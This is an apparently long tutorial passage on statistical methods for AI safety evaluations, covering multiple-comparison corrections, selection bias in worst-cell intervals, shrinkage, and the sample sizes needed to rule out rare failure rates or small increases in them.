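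When a developer claims that a fix works, a false rejection becomes the more serious error. The null hypothesis is that the fix changes nothing, so rejecting it wrongly could put an unrepaired model in front of users, while missing an improvement only delays the release. FWER control is appropriate here, or the rule that every category must pass. But a fix can also cause new failures in categories it wasn't meant to repair, and looking for those is screening. The same grid can therefore use a strict rule for claiming improvements and a lenient one for detecting new failures, if the evaluator decides in advance which rule applies to each comparison.

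A stricter limit also leaves more cells in which the test had little chance of detecting a real effect. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree, draws a conclusion from a test only where the power at Holm's limit is at least 80%. Safety evaluators could adopt the same rule and mark the remaining cells as undecided.

### Deciding what belongs in the family

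All these guarantees apply to a family of tests, and an evaluator who chooses the family after seeing the p-values can often get the answer they want. A workable rule is to include every test whose rejection would be evidence for the same claim, and to list those tests before running the evaluation.

Splitting a family of tests weakens the protection against false rejections. If an evaluator divides 90 tests into ten families, one per model, and limits the FWER to 5% in each, the chance of at least one false rejection across all ten can reach 40% when the families are independent. That is acceptable if the report draws a separate conclusion about each model, but misleading if it then highlights the one model with a significant result.

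Padding a grid with extra comparisons can make other results significant or stop them from being significant. Suppose the smallest of ten p-values is 0.02. Its Benjamini-Hochberg limit is 0.005, so it is not significant. If the evaluator adds 20 attacks already known to be effective, the p-value of 0.02 ranks 21st of 30, and its limit rises to 0.035, which makes it significant. A developer who would rather not find new failures can instead add comparisons in which nothing is likely to change. A p-value of 0.004 is significant as the smallest of ten but not as the smallest of 30, where the limit is 0.0017.

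The family also has to include comparisons that the evaluator made but did not report. In *evalci*, the paper on a Python library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) applied this rule to a published table of nine models' scores on a 14,042-question knowledge test. Ranking the models implies all 36 pairwise comparisons, not just the eight between neighbours. After a Holm correction for 36 tests, three of those eight gaps were not significant.

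Those three results also depend on the choice of error rate. The published scores imply unadjusted p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the three gaps, and the other 33 comparisons are highly significant. The largest p-value in the family is below 0.05, so Benjamini-Hochberg would reject all 36 null hypotheses. Chandrahas had only total scores, so had to use an unpaired test, which is probably less powerful here than a paired one.

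### Three published choices

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrail models, which screen messages for harmful content, on the same 1,445 prompts. Ten models form 45 pairs, so Young used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/45 = 0.0011. The most accurate model beat each of the other nine with a p-value below 0.001.

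FWER control suits this claim because Young identified the best model from the data, and one false rejection would make the ranking wrong. The result could pass the strict threshold because the test was paired. The top two models scored 85.3% and 82.8%, a gap of about 36 prompts. An unpaired test of those scores gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant even without a correction.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight small models before and after quantization. They used exact McNemar tests and applied Holm's correction across the eight models, separately for each benchmark and compression level. With 4-bit weights, four models refused significantly fewer of 520 harmful requests, and none refused significantly more.

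This choice allows a separate conclusion about each benchmark, but it doesn't protect the study as a whole. Four benchmarks at two levels of compression make eight families, so the chance of at least one false rejection could be as high as 34% if the families were independent. For 80 changes in how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, Abbas and colleagues used no correction and compared the number of significant changes with the number expected by chance. Eleven of the 95% intervals excluded zero, against about four expected by chance, but the changes had no consistent direction. A count like this suggests that some of the effects are real but doesn't show which ones.

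*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) used different error rates for different purposes. It tested whether heavily compressed models can still define the rare words they use in sentences. The paper applied Benjamini-Hochberg to a broad sweep of 436 comparisons, and 95 of the 127 results with p-values below 0.05 remained significant. If nearly all the nulls were true, about 22 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so up to about a sixth of the original 127 could be false. The correction nominally limits the expected share of false discoveries among the remaining 95 to 5%.

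Their main claim was that compression harms definitions more than it harms the use of words. They checked this with nine planned tests, one per model, and eight remained significant after Holm correction. The ninth had a p-value of 0.084, so it would not have been significant even without correction. This division between sweep and main claim is a good model for safety grids.

Two details show how hard it is to fix a family of tests in advance. One of the nine tests used the last compression level at which one model still worked, which the researchers could know only after running that model, at least in a pilot. Singh and colleagues also rest their main claim mostly on two other sets of tests, which they left out of both families because those sets address a different kind of question. They corrected each set separately, and every significant result remained significant.

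### Small cells make corrections stricter than they look

An exact McNemar p-value can take only certain values, and the gaps between them matter more at the low thresholds that corrections impose. Suppose a grid has 25 comparisons, of which ten have 13 discordant pairs each and 15 have five or fewer. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/25 = 0.002. With 13 pairs, a 13-to-0 split has a p-value of 0.00024 and a 12-to-1 split has 0.0034, so only the 13-to-0 split passes. The other 15 tests cannot reach the threshold. The chance of any false rejection in the grid is then at most 10 × 0.00024 = 0.24%, about a twentieth of the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept.

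The comparisons by Abbas and colleagues include two tests that could not have been significant. On the harmful requests, 4-bit compression changed only four of 520 outcomes for each of two models. For one model, all four changes were from refusal to non-refusal, but even with every change in the same direction, the exact p-value is 0.125. Both tests counted towards Holm's correction, which made no difference here because the other results were either very strong or very weak.

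In 1990 Robert Tarone proposed a version of Bonferroni that counts only the tests able to reach the threshold. In the invented grid, dividing by ten instead of 25 gives a threshold of 0.005. Only the ten larger tests can reach it, so the count matches the divisor. A 12-to-1 split now passes, and the FWER is still at most 3.4%.

Discrete FDR methods adjust Benjamini-Hochberg in a similar way. The ordinary procedure assumes that each true null has a probability t of producing a p-value of t or less. A discrete method replaces t with each test's actual probability of doing so, which is often much smaller, and this allows a looser cut-off. These methods are worth considering for grids with many near-empty cells. Mid-p values are easier to use and recover some of the same power, but without the strict guarantee.

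Arawjo measured how much the corrections reduced power in the evalstats simulations, which compared three to 20 groups on the same items. The table gives the results for pass-or-fail data. Power is the share of runs in which the truly best group differed significantly from every other group.

| Correction | FWER, simulated | Power, simulated | FWER, real results | Power, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
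| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

All the procedures except Romano-Wolf started from mid-p McNemar values, yet their error rates were still well below 5%. The family-wise error rate for Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer was 0.2% with 15 simulated items and 2.6% with 100.

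The low FWER for Benjamini-Hochberg in these simulations comes from scenarios in which no groups differ, where the FDR and the FWER are equal. In a grid with many real effects, the procedure's FWER can be much higher.

Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for evaluations with 30 or more items and Shaffer for smaller ones. But if any group has fewer than five instances of its rarer outcome, Shaffer is the better choice for all comparisons, because Romano-Wolf can then produce too many false positives. Many safety grids fall under this exception, since a model that fails 2% of the time is expected to fail only once in 50 prompts.

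### The case against correcting

Some statisticians reject these corrections altogether. In his 1990 article *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that the corrections assume chance explains everything in the data, which scientists have little reason to believe. Corrections also make researchers overlook real effects, and Rothman thought it better to follow some leads that turn out to be wrong.

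That argument is strong for a screen with follow-up, where it leads to much the same advice as the table of missed hazards. It is weaker when nobody will repeat the evaluation, or when a report shows only the most striking of 90 cells. An evaluator who prefers not to correct should at least publish all the p-values so readers can apply their own correction.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, object instead to the focus on false positives and propose analysing all the comparisons together in one hierarchical model. Gelman (2017) calls null hypotheses of exactly zero effect "hypotheses of zero interest to me". In a grid, almost any change of wording probably has some effect, so the useful questions are how large the effect is and in which direction.

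A hierarchical model assumes that the real effects in different cells come from a common distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a cell has an observed effect y with standard error s, and the distribution is normal, the model's estimate is

$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu)$$

*Partial pooling* moves each cell's estimate towards the average, with noisy cells moving furthest. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and raises the evidence needed to call a result significant.

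Suppose one cell's failure rate rises by 12 points with a standard error of 4, and the average effect across the grid is zero. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the estimate becomes 6 points with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 11.5. If their standard deviation is only 2 points, the estimate is 2.4 and the interval runs from −1.1 to 5.9. In general, with μ = 0, the interval excludes zero only when

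$$|y|>1.96\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}}$$

This cut-off is 2.8 standard errors when τ = s and 4.4 when τ = s/2, compared with 3.5 for Bonferroni with 100 tests. The hierarchical model can therefore be more lenient or stricter than Bonferroni, depending on how much the real effects vary. The number of comparisons does not enter the formula, so adding irrelevant tests affects the result only if it changes the estimates of μ and τ.

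These benefits depend on the model. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), a post on Gelman's blog, states that its result assumes a correct prior distribution and a correct model of the data. For safety, the most worrying violation of these assumptions is a grid in which nearly every condition is harmless and one is very harmful. A normal distribution makes such an outlier implausible, so the model shrinks the one result that matters. In the example, a real increase of 12 points would appear as 2.4. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a heavier-tailed distribution, collecting more data in each cell, and always showing the raw rates next to the pooled ones.

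Pooling also doesn't help with choices made outside the model. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman's later remark that "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons". By then Gelman was writing about researchers who settle on an analysis after seeing the data. An evaluator who tries three judges and reports only the most interesting results has the same problem, whatever model they fit afterwards.

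A mixed model does not automatically correct for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one with random effects for questions but a fixed effect for each language model. Because it pools only the differences between questions, the pairwise comparisons between language models still need a correction. In a simulation with four equally good models, the six uncorrected comparisons had a family-wise error rate of 19.2%, and Bonferroni reduced it to 4.2%.

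Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm. Only two of those three were also significant under the mixed model. The third pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, which does not show that the two models are equally good.

To pool results across a safety grid, an evaluator has to give the effects of the conditions themselves a common distribution, for example by letting each condition's effect vary between prompt categories. The mixed models that Keller and colleagues describe for NIST also split the variation in results by source. Applied to the conditions, this gives an estimate of τ, which shows how strongly the mixed model will pull each cell towards the average. With only three or four conditions, that estimate is very uncertain, and Holm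 is the safer choice for a claim that has to be right.

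## Can the interval for the worst cell be taken at face value?

An evaluator with a grid of 100 failure rates will often quote the highest one in the summary, along with its 95% interval. Suppose every cell has a true failure rate of 5% and contains 50 independent responses. A single cell has a 1.2% chance of showing 7 or more failures. If the cells are independent too, the chance that at least one of them does so is

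$$1-(1-0.0118)^{100}\approx 69\%$$

The 95% Wilson interval for 7 failures in 50 is 7.0% to 26.2%, which excludes the true rate. Six failures are enough to exclude it (5.6% to 23.8%), and 98% of such grids have a cell with at least six. The Wilson interval for the worst cell therefore contains the true rate only about 2% of the time. For a cell that the evaluator chose before seeing the results, the same interval contains it 96% of the time.

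### Why extreme cells mislead

An observed failure rate is the true rate plus a chance error. Picking the highest observed rate favours cells whose error was large and positive, so the observed rate of the worst cell is too high on average. This holds even when the true rates differ. Let p̂ⱼ be the observed rate in cell j, pⱼ the true rate, and s the cell with the highest observed rate. Then

$$\operatorname{E}[\hat p_s]=\operatorname{E}\bigl[\max_j \hat p_j\bigr]\;\ge\;\max_j p_j\;\ge\;\operatorname{E}[p_s]$$

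The first inequality holds because the highest observed rate is never below the observed rate of the truly worst cell, which equals that cell's true rate on average. The second holds because no cell has a true rate above the maximum. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the best cell looks better than it is.

In the invented grid, the worst cell has 7.04 failures on average, or 14.1%, nearly three times the true rate. With ten cells instead of 100, the worst cell's average would be 10.1%. The best cell almost always has no failures. If the true rate were 20% everywhere, there would be an 85% chance that some cell had four failures or fewer, and the Wilson interval for four failures is 3.2% to 18.8%, which is entirely below the true rate. An evaluator who tried 100 system prompts and published the interval for the safest one could easily report a rate that is too low.

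Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and decision theorists call a version of it the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces the second name to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

The size of the selection bias depends on how clearly one cell stands out. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% intervals for the top-ranked candidate. The intervals contained that candidate's true value less than 1% of the time when all candidates were equally good, 78% of the time when they differed moderately, and 89% of the time when they differed greatly. In Buskila's medical baseline, the model failed on 87% of drug-combination questions and 33% of questions in the next-worst category. Almost any repeat of that evaluation would select the same category, so selection adds practically no bias there.

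Scores on most leaderboards are much closer together. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split the tasks of 14 language model benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the top model's mean score differed by 2.38 percentage points between the halves.

Xu and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no new data. It repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark with replacement, ranks the models again, and records how far the top model's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess, scaled down to account for the full benchmark's larger size, estimates the bias. In the split-half test, this correction reduced the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. On the full benchmarks, the estimated bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two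 largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. They calculate that halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks, and they warn that the method can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

### Intervals that are all correct at once

One remedy is to widen every interval in the grid enough that all of them are probably correct together. If they are all correct, so is the interval for the worst cell, or for any other cell a reader picks out after seeing the results.

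If each of m independent intervals misses with probability a, all of them contain their true rates with probability (1 − a)ᵐ. Setting this to 95% gives the Šidák level:

$$a=1-0.95^{1/m}$$

For 100 cells, the Šidák formula gives a = 0.000513, so each interval needs a confidence level of 99.949%. The formula requires independent cells, which a grid with shared prompts doesn't have. Bonferroni's level, 1 − 0.05/m, is 99.95% here and works under any dependence, so the Šidák formula gains almost nothing. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that this protection also covers any rule for choosing cells, including one the evaluator makes up after looking at the data.

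Their own method, the zoom correction, can give a narrower interval for the winner by largely ignoring candidates clearly out of contention. It gives the same interval as Bonferroni whenever the Bonferroni intervals of the highest and lowest candidates overlap. Those intervals nearly always overlap in a grid with 50 responses per cell and low failure rates, so the method helps mainly when a few cells are far worse than the rest.

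Another option is not to name a single worst cell. Arawjo's evalstats widens its intervals for the differences between conditions so that they hold simultaneously, and it groups conditions into bands when it can't separate them. Xu and colleagues found that 13 of the 173 entries on a software benchmark shared the leading group.

### Intervals for a handful of selected cells

An evaluator who highlights five cells may not need all 100 intervals to be correct. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, extended the false discovery rate to this situation. If R is the number of selected cells and V the number of their intervals that miss the true rate, the *false coverage rate* (FCR) is

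$$\text{FCR}=\operatorname{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

To keep the false coverage rate (the expected share of selected cells' intervals that miss the true value) at or below q, the evaluator gives each of the R cells selected from m an interval at level 1 − Rq/m. For the five worst of 100 cells and q = 0.05, that level is 1 − 5 × 0.05/100, or 99.75%.

The reason is simple when the evaluator fixes R in advance. If all 100 cells had 99.75% intervals, on average at most 0.25 of those intervals would miss the true value. Even if every miss fell among the five highlighted cells, the average share of those five intervals that miss would be at most 0.25/5, or 5%. This holds for any dependence between the cells and any rule for choosing the five.

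The table compares the three levels. The last two columns are exact results for the invented grid, in which every true rate is 5%.

| Level and method | Interval for 7 in 50 | Misses among the five worst cells | Chance of any miss in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, Wilson | 7.0% to 26.2% | 69% | 98% |
| 95%, Clopper-Pearson | 5.8% to 26.7% | 24% | 69% |
| 99.75%, Wilson | 4.8% to 34.3% | 6.4% | 27% |
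| 99.75%, Clopper-Pearson | 3.3% to 34.1% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 99.949%, Wilson | 4.2% to 37.8% | 6.4% | 27% |
| 99.949%, Clopper-Pearson | 2.5% to 37.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

For 7 failures in 50, the 99.75% Wilson interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary 95% interval, and the simultaneous interval is about 1.75 times as wide. At the simultaneous level, which is the strictest, all 100 Wilson intervals should contain their true rates 95% of the time, but they do so only 73% of the time. The normal approximation behind the Wilson interval is least accurate far out in the tail of a skewed distribution, which is the part these corrections use. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least the stated coverage at every level, so it is the better choice for selected or simultaneous intervals with low failure rates, although Wilson is the better default for a single cell.

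The false coverage rate (FCR) is an average over the highlighted cells, and the misses tend to fall on the most extreme one. With five highlighted cells, the interval for the worst could miss 25% of the time and the FCR would still be 5% if the other four never missed. A summary that reports only the worst cell has R = 1, so the formula gives a confidence level of 1 − q/m, which is the Bonferroni level.

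### When the data decide how many cells to highlight

If the evaluator instead highlights every cell with an observed rate above 10%, R varies, and the simple argument fails because misses might be most common when few cells are selected. If the cells are independent, the FCR still stays at or below q, by the same cancellation that proves the Benjamini-Hochberg bound. The cancellation works here because, once a given cell's observed rate is above 10%, the other cells alone determine R.

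This requires a rule under which a selected cell's own result doesn't affect how many cells are selected. A fixed threshold qualifies, as does the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In SudoBench, where Benjamini-Hochberg rejected 61 of 90 null hypotheses, the matching intervals have a confidence level of 1 − 61 × 0.05/90, or 96.6%. A rule that highlights only the worst cell if its rate exceeds 20%, and the worst five otherwise, does not qualify. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that R may have to be smaller than the number of selected cells, depending on the rule and the dependence between cells. For the 20% rule, R = 1 would be safe.

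The same paper describes intervals built from e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. These intervals control the FCR under any dependence and any selection rule, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that the analyst doesn't need to know the rule. But converting an ordinary interval into an e-value interval generally requires a higher confidence level. For a grid with shared prompts, it is easier to fix the number of highlighted cells in advance or to use Bonferroni intervals.

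If the evaluator reports every cell, R equals m and the formula gives the ordinary 95% level. Ordinary intervals are therefore fine for a complete table or chart that singles out no cell, as long as readers understand that about five intervals in 100 may miss the true value. They are also fine for a cell that the evaluator named before collecting the data. They are not adequate for a headline about the worst cell, even if the full table is in an appendix.

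### Fresh samples for the selected cells

Across repeated evaluations, a Bonferroni interval for whichever cell comes out worst contains that cell's true value at least as often as its nominal level, but coverage may fall below that level in the cases where a particular cell comes out worst. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest with one truly superior candidate and gave the winner a 90% Bonferroni interval. The interval contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an inferior candidate won.

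In *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, Hoff and Tokdar (2025) give the example of a county superintendent who uses test scores to find an underperforming school. The superintendent may be satisfied if the intervals are right on average over the schools that could be chosen. The chosen school's staff will want an interval that is reliable when their school is the one selected. A developer whose model comes out worst in a safety grid is in the same position as the staff. Hoff and Tokdar prove that, for normally distributed estimates, an interval that uses only the original data and always meets the staff's stronger standard must have infinite expected width.

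The evaluator can avoid the problem by using the first round only to choose cells, then collecting new responses for those cells and computing ordinary intervals from the new responses alone. The first round's chance errors don't affect the second, so each interval has its usual coverage however the evaluator chose the cells. If the worst cell has 3 failures in 50 new responses, its Wilson interval is 2.1% to 16.2%, narrower than any of the corrected intervals in the table.

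Because only a few cells need new data, the evaluator can draw larger samples for them. Five cells with 250 new responses each require 1,250 responses, a quarter of the original 5,000. With 13 failures in 250 responses, a cell's interval is 3.1% to 8.7%.

If the claim is about prompts of that kind in general, the new responses should come from new prompts. A cell may have come out worst because it happened to get unusually hard prompts, and sampling those prompts again would keep its estimated rate too high. The evaluator should also leave the first round out of the final estimate. In the invented grid, pooling 50 old and 50 new responses would give the worst cell an average rate of 9.5%, still almost twice the true rate. Reporting only the worst of the five retested cells would repeat the selection on a smaller scale, so that cell would need a 99% interval under the Bonferroni correction.

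If the evaluator can't collect new data, they can split the existing prompts at random, choose cells using one half and estimate their rates using the other. This gives the same guarantee, but with 25 responses per cell in each half, both the choice and the estimate are much less precise.

### Shrinking the estimates

Another remedy is to move each cell's estimate towards a value based on the other cells, as the hierarchical models described earlier do. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of this for language models' accuracy on individual topics. The method combines the observed accuracy on a topic with a prediction from a regression fitted to all the topics. The observed accuracy gets more weight when the topic has many questions or the regression predicts poorly.

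The combined estimates had about 30% lower mean squared error than raw averages. Their 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than Wilson intervals and, on most datasets, contained the true accuracy more than 90% of the time. In the invented grid, shrinkage would move the worst cell's estimate most of the way from 14% toward 5%, because the observed rates vary only slightly more than they would by chance.

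Shrinkage relies on the assumptions that the other cells are a good guide to the one in question and that the evaluator can estimate how much the true rates vary around the prediction. Hoff and Tokdar note that shrinkage intervals can have the right coverage on average across groups but much lower coverage for a group whose true value is far from the others. An evaluator should therefore draw fresh samples from an extreme cell before accepting a shrunken estimate that makes it look ordinary.

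## Does a clean cell or a non-significant test show that a model is safe?

Neither a cell with no failures nor a non-significant test is enough to show that a model is safe. A cell with no failures describes only the prompts in that cell. If a new version of the model is not significantly worse than the old one, that means only that the p-value was above 0.05. To show that a failure rate, or an increase in one, is below a limit, the evaluator has to name the limit and collect enough data to rule out anything higher.

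### What a large p-value leaves open

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, give two possible reasons for a non-significant result. Either there is no meaningful difference, or there is one but the study had too few observations or too much variation to detect it.

Small cells often have too few observations to detect a real increase in failures. Suppose a rewording raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points and changes the outcome of 20% of prompts. With 50 prompts, McNemar's test detects the increase only about 35% of the time.

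If a non-significant result counts as a pass, a smaller evaluation is easier to pass. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, make this objection to projects that count a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat are non-significant. Two studies can almost always meet that criterion if their samples are small enough. In a safety grid, an evaluation with five prompts would always pass, because the exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach 0.05.

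*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* allows researchers to act as if the null hypothesis were true after a non-significant result only if the study had enough power to detect a stated effect, and they accept that they may be wrong in any single case. But with the usual 80% power, a test would still miss a harmful change of exactly the stated size one time in five.

### How many clean prompts a limit requires

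The equation behind the exact one-sided limit for a clean cell, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, also gives the number of clean independent prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of p or higher:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 clean prompts. The number needed is almost inversely proportional to the limit, rising to 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

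Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would miss this target 26% of the time by failing at least once in 299 prompts. An evaluator can make this less likely by allowing one failure in a larger sample. With 473 prompts and at most one failure, the test still rules out a failure rate of 1% at the same error level, and the model with a 0.1% rate passes 92% of the time. The evaluator must choose the larger sample before starting, because adding prompts after a failure would raise the error rate.

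A developer still needs only 299 clean prompts per cell to claim that all 30 cells of a grid are below 1%. If the developer instead lists whichever cells happen to pass, a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 637 prompts per cell.

### What a clean benchmark can establish

A clean benchmark can be good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur argues that critics go too far when they dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If there are no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%.

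| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Clean prompts to rule out this rate | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

The last column compares two hypotheses: that the model fails at the rate shown, and that it fails half as often. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate. The ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses is

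$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

and an evaluator multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. When p is 1%, 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. When p is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

The factor needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The evidence then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts when the rate in question is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

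Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. When a failure rate of 1% is compared with half that rate, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. However, a model averages 5.2 failures in 520 prompts at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of almost 7. A single failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%, and the clean result is the stronger evidence only when that rate is above about 0.13%, so a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only between those two rates.

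A reproduced failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but no number of clean prompts can show that it can't.

All these figures assume independent trials. If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes them all would rise from 0.5% to 2.6% under a beta-binomial distribution.

A clean result also applies only to prompts like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

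When failures are very rare, a more effective way of provoking them helps more than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence. This comparison depends on the accuracy of the two success rates, which evaluators rarely measure. Measuring the 90% requires trying the campaign on models known to be unsafe. The campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

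### Planning a paired comparison

The number of prompts a McNemar test needs depends on two quantities. Let ψ be the expected share of prompts whose outcome changes, and δ the expected net increase in the failure rate. Over n prompts, b − c has mean nδ and variance n(ψ − δ²). The chi-square version of the test rejects the null hypothesis when b − c is more than about z√(nψ) from zero, where z is 1.96 for a 5% test. For 80% power, the mean has to be 0.84 standard deviations beyond that cut-off:

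$$n\delta=z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{n\psi}+z_\beta\sqrt{n(\psi-\delta^2)}$$

Here zα/2 is 1.96 and zβ is 0.84. Solving for n gives

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi}+z_\beta\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The manual for *power pairedproportions*, a sample-size command in the statistics package Stata, uses this approach and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor. For a 10-point increase, the formula gives 155 prompts if 20% of outcomes change and 312 if 40% do. The extra changes cancel out, leaving the net increase the same, but they add noise.

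| Net increase (δ) | Outcomes that change (ψ) | One test | 20 tests, Bonferroni | 90 tests, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 155 | 296 | 366 |
| 10 points | 40% | 312 | 595 | 734 |
| 5 points | 20% | 626 | 1,192 | 1,472 |

A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests nearly doubles the number of prompts needed, but going from 20 to 90 tests adds only about another quarter. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the number is between the one-test and Bonferroni figures and depends on how many other differences in the grid are real. Detecting an increase half as large, with ψ unchanged, takes roughly four times as many prompts.

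The formula is for the chi-square version of the test. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p version needed at most three more pairs to reach the same power, while the exact test needed considerably more.

Evaluators usually have to estimate ψ from a pilot run, and ψ can matter as much as δ. In an example from Stata's manual, support for a party falls from 53% to 43% between two elections. With 100 voters, power is 35% if the correlation between their two votes is 0.2 and 87% if it is 0.8. A safety evaluator can raise this correlation, and so reduce ψ, by drawing several samples per prompt and using the sign-flip test.

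Comparing rare failure rates takes far more data. Kaur calculates that an unpaired two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. Kaplan similarly estimates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. Pairing could reduce Kaur's requirement to about 1,570 prompts, but only in the best case, where some failures disappear and no new ones appear.

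### Are common safety datasets too small?

Most public safety datasets are much smaller than that. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often test only 40 to 159 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. An attack with a true success rate of 55% could easily produce the same result.

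Beyer and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. They estimate from a chart that o1 responded correctly to 232 prompts and Claude to 222. Their test gives a p-value of 0.12, so they conclude that the public data alone cannot show that o1 is better at avoiding needless refusals. They add that larger internal datasets did support the original paper's conclusions.

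But that test treats the two models' results as independent, even though both models received the same prompts. If o1 failed only on prompts that Claude also failed on, the discordant pairs would split 10 to 0 and the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.002. If the models had no failures in common, the split would be 28 to 18 and the p-value about 0.18. We can't tell from the totals which case is closer to the truth. Part of the problem is therefore that researchers publish totals without the paired outcomes, which would be easy to add.

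Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small datasets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per prompt, so many academic groups could not do this research with larger datasets. Small datasets can also reveal large effects. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that used 50 prompts to show that attacks tailored to each model had very high success rates. If an attack works on 45 of 50 prompts, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%, which is narrow enough to show that the model's defences are poor. By the paired formula, detecting a 50-point increase when 60% of outcomes change takes fewer than 20 prompts.

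This defence works for studies that demonstrate a vulnerability, but it does not help a developer show that a vulnerability is absent or that a fix has no side effects. Those claims require ruling out small effects as well as large ones.

### Testing for a tolerable increase

To show that a change is harmless enough, the evaluator reverses the usual null hypothesis and assumes that the change raises the failure rate by at least Δ, the smallest increase that would matter. Rejecting this null shows that any increase is smaller than Δ. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) traces the approach to drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

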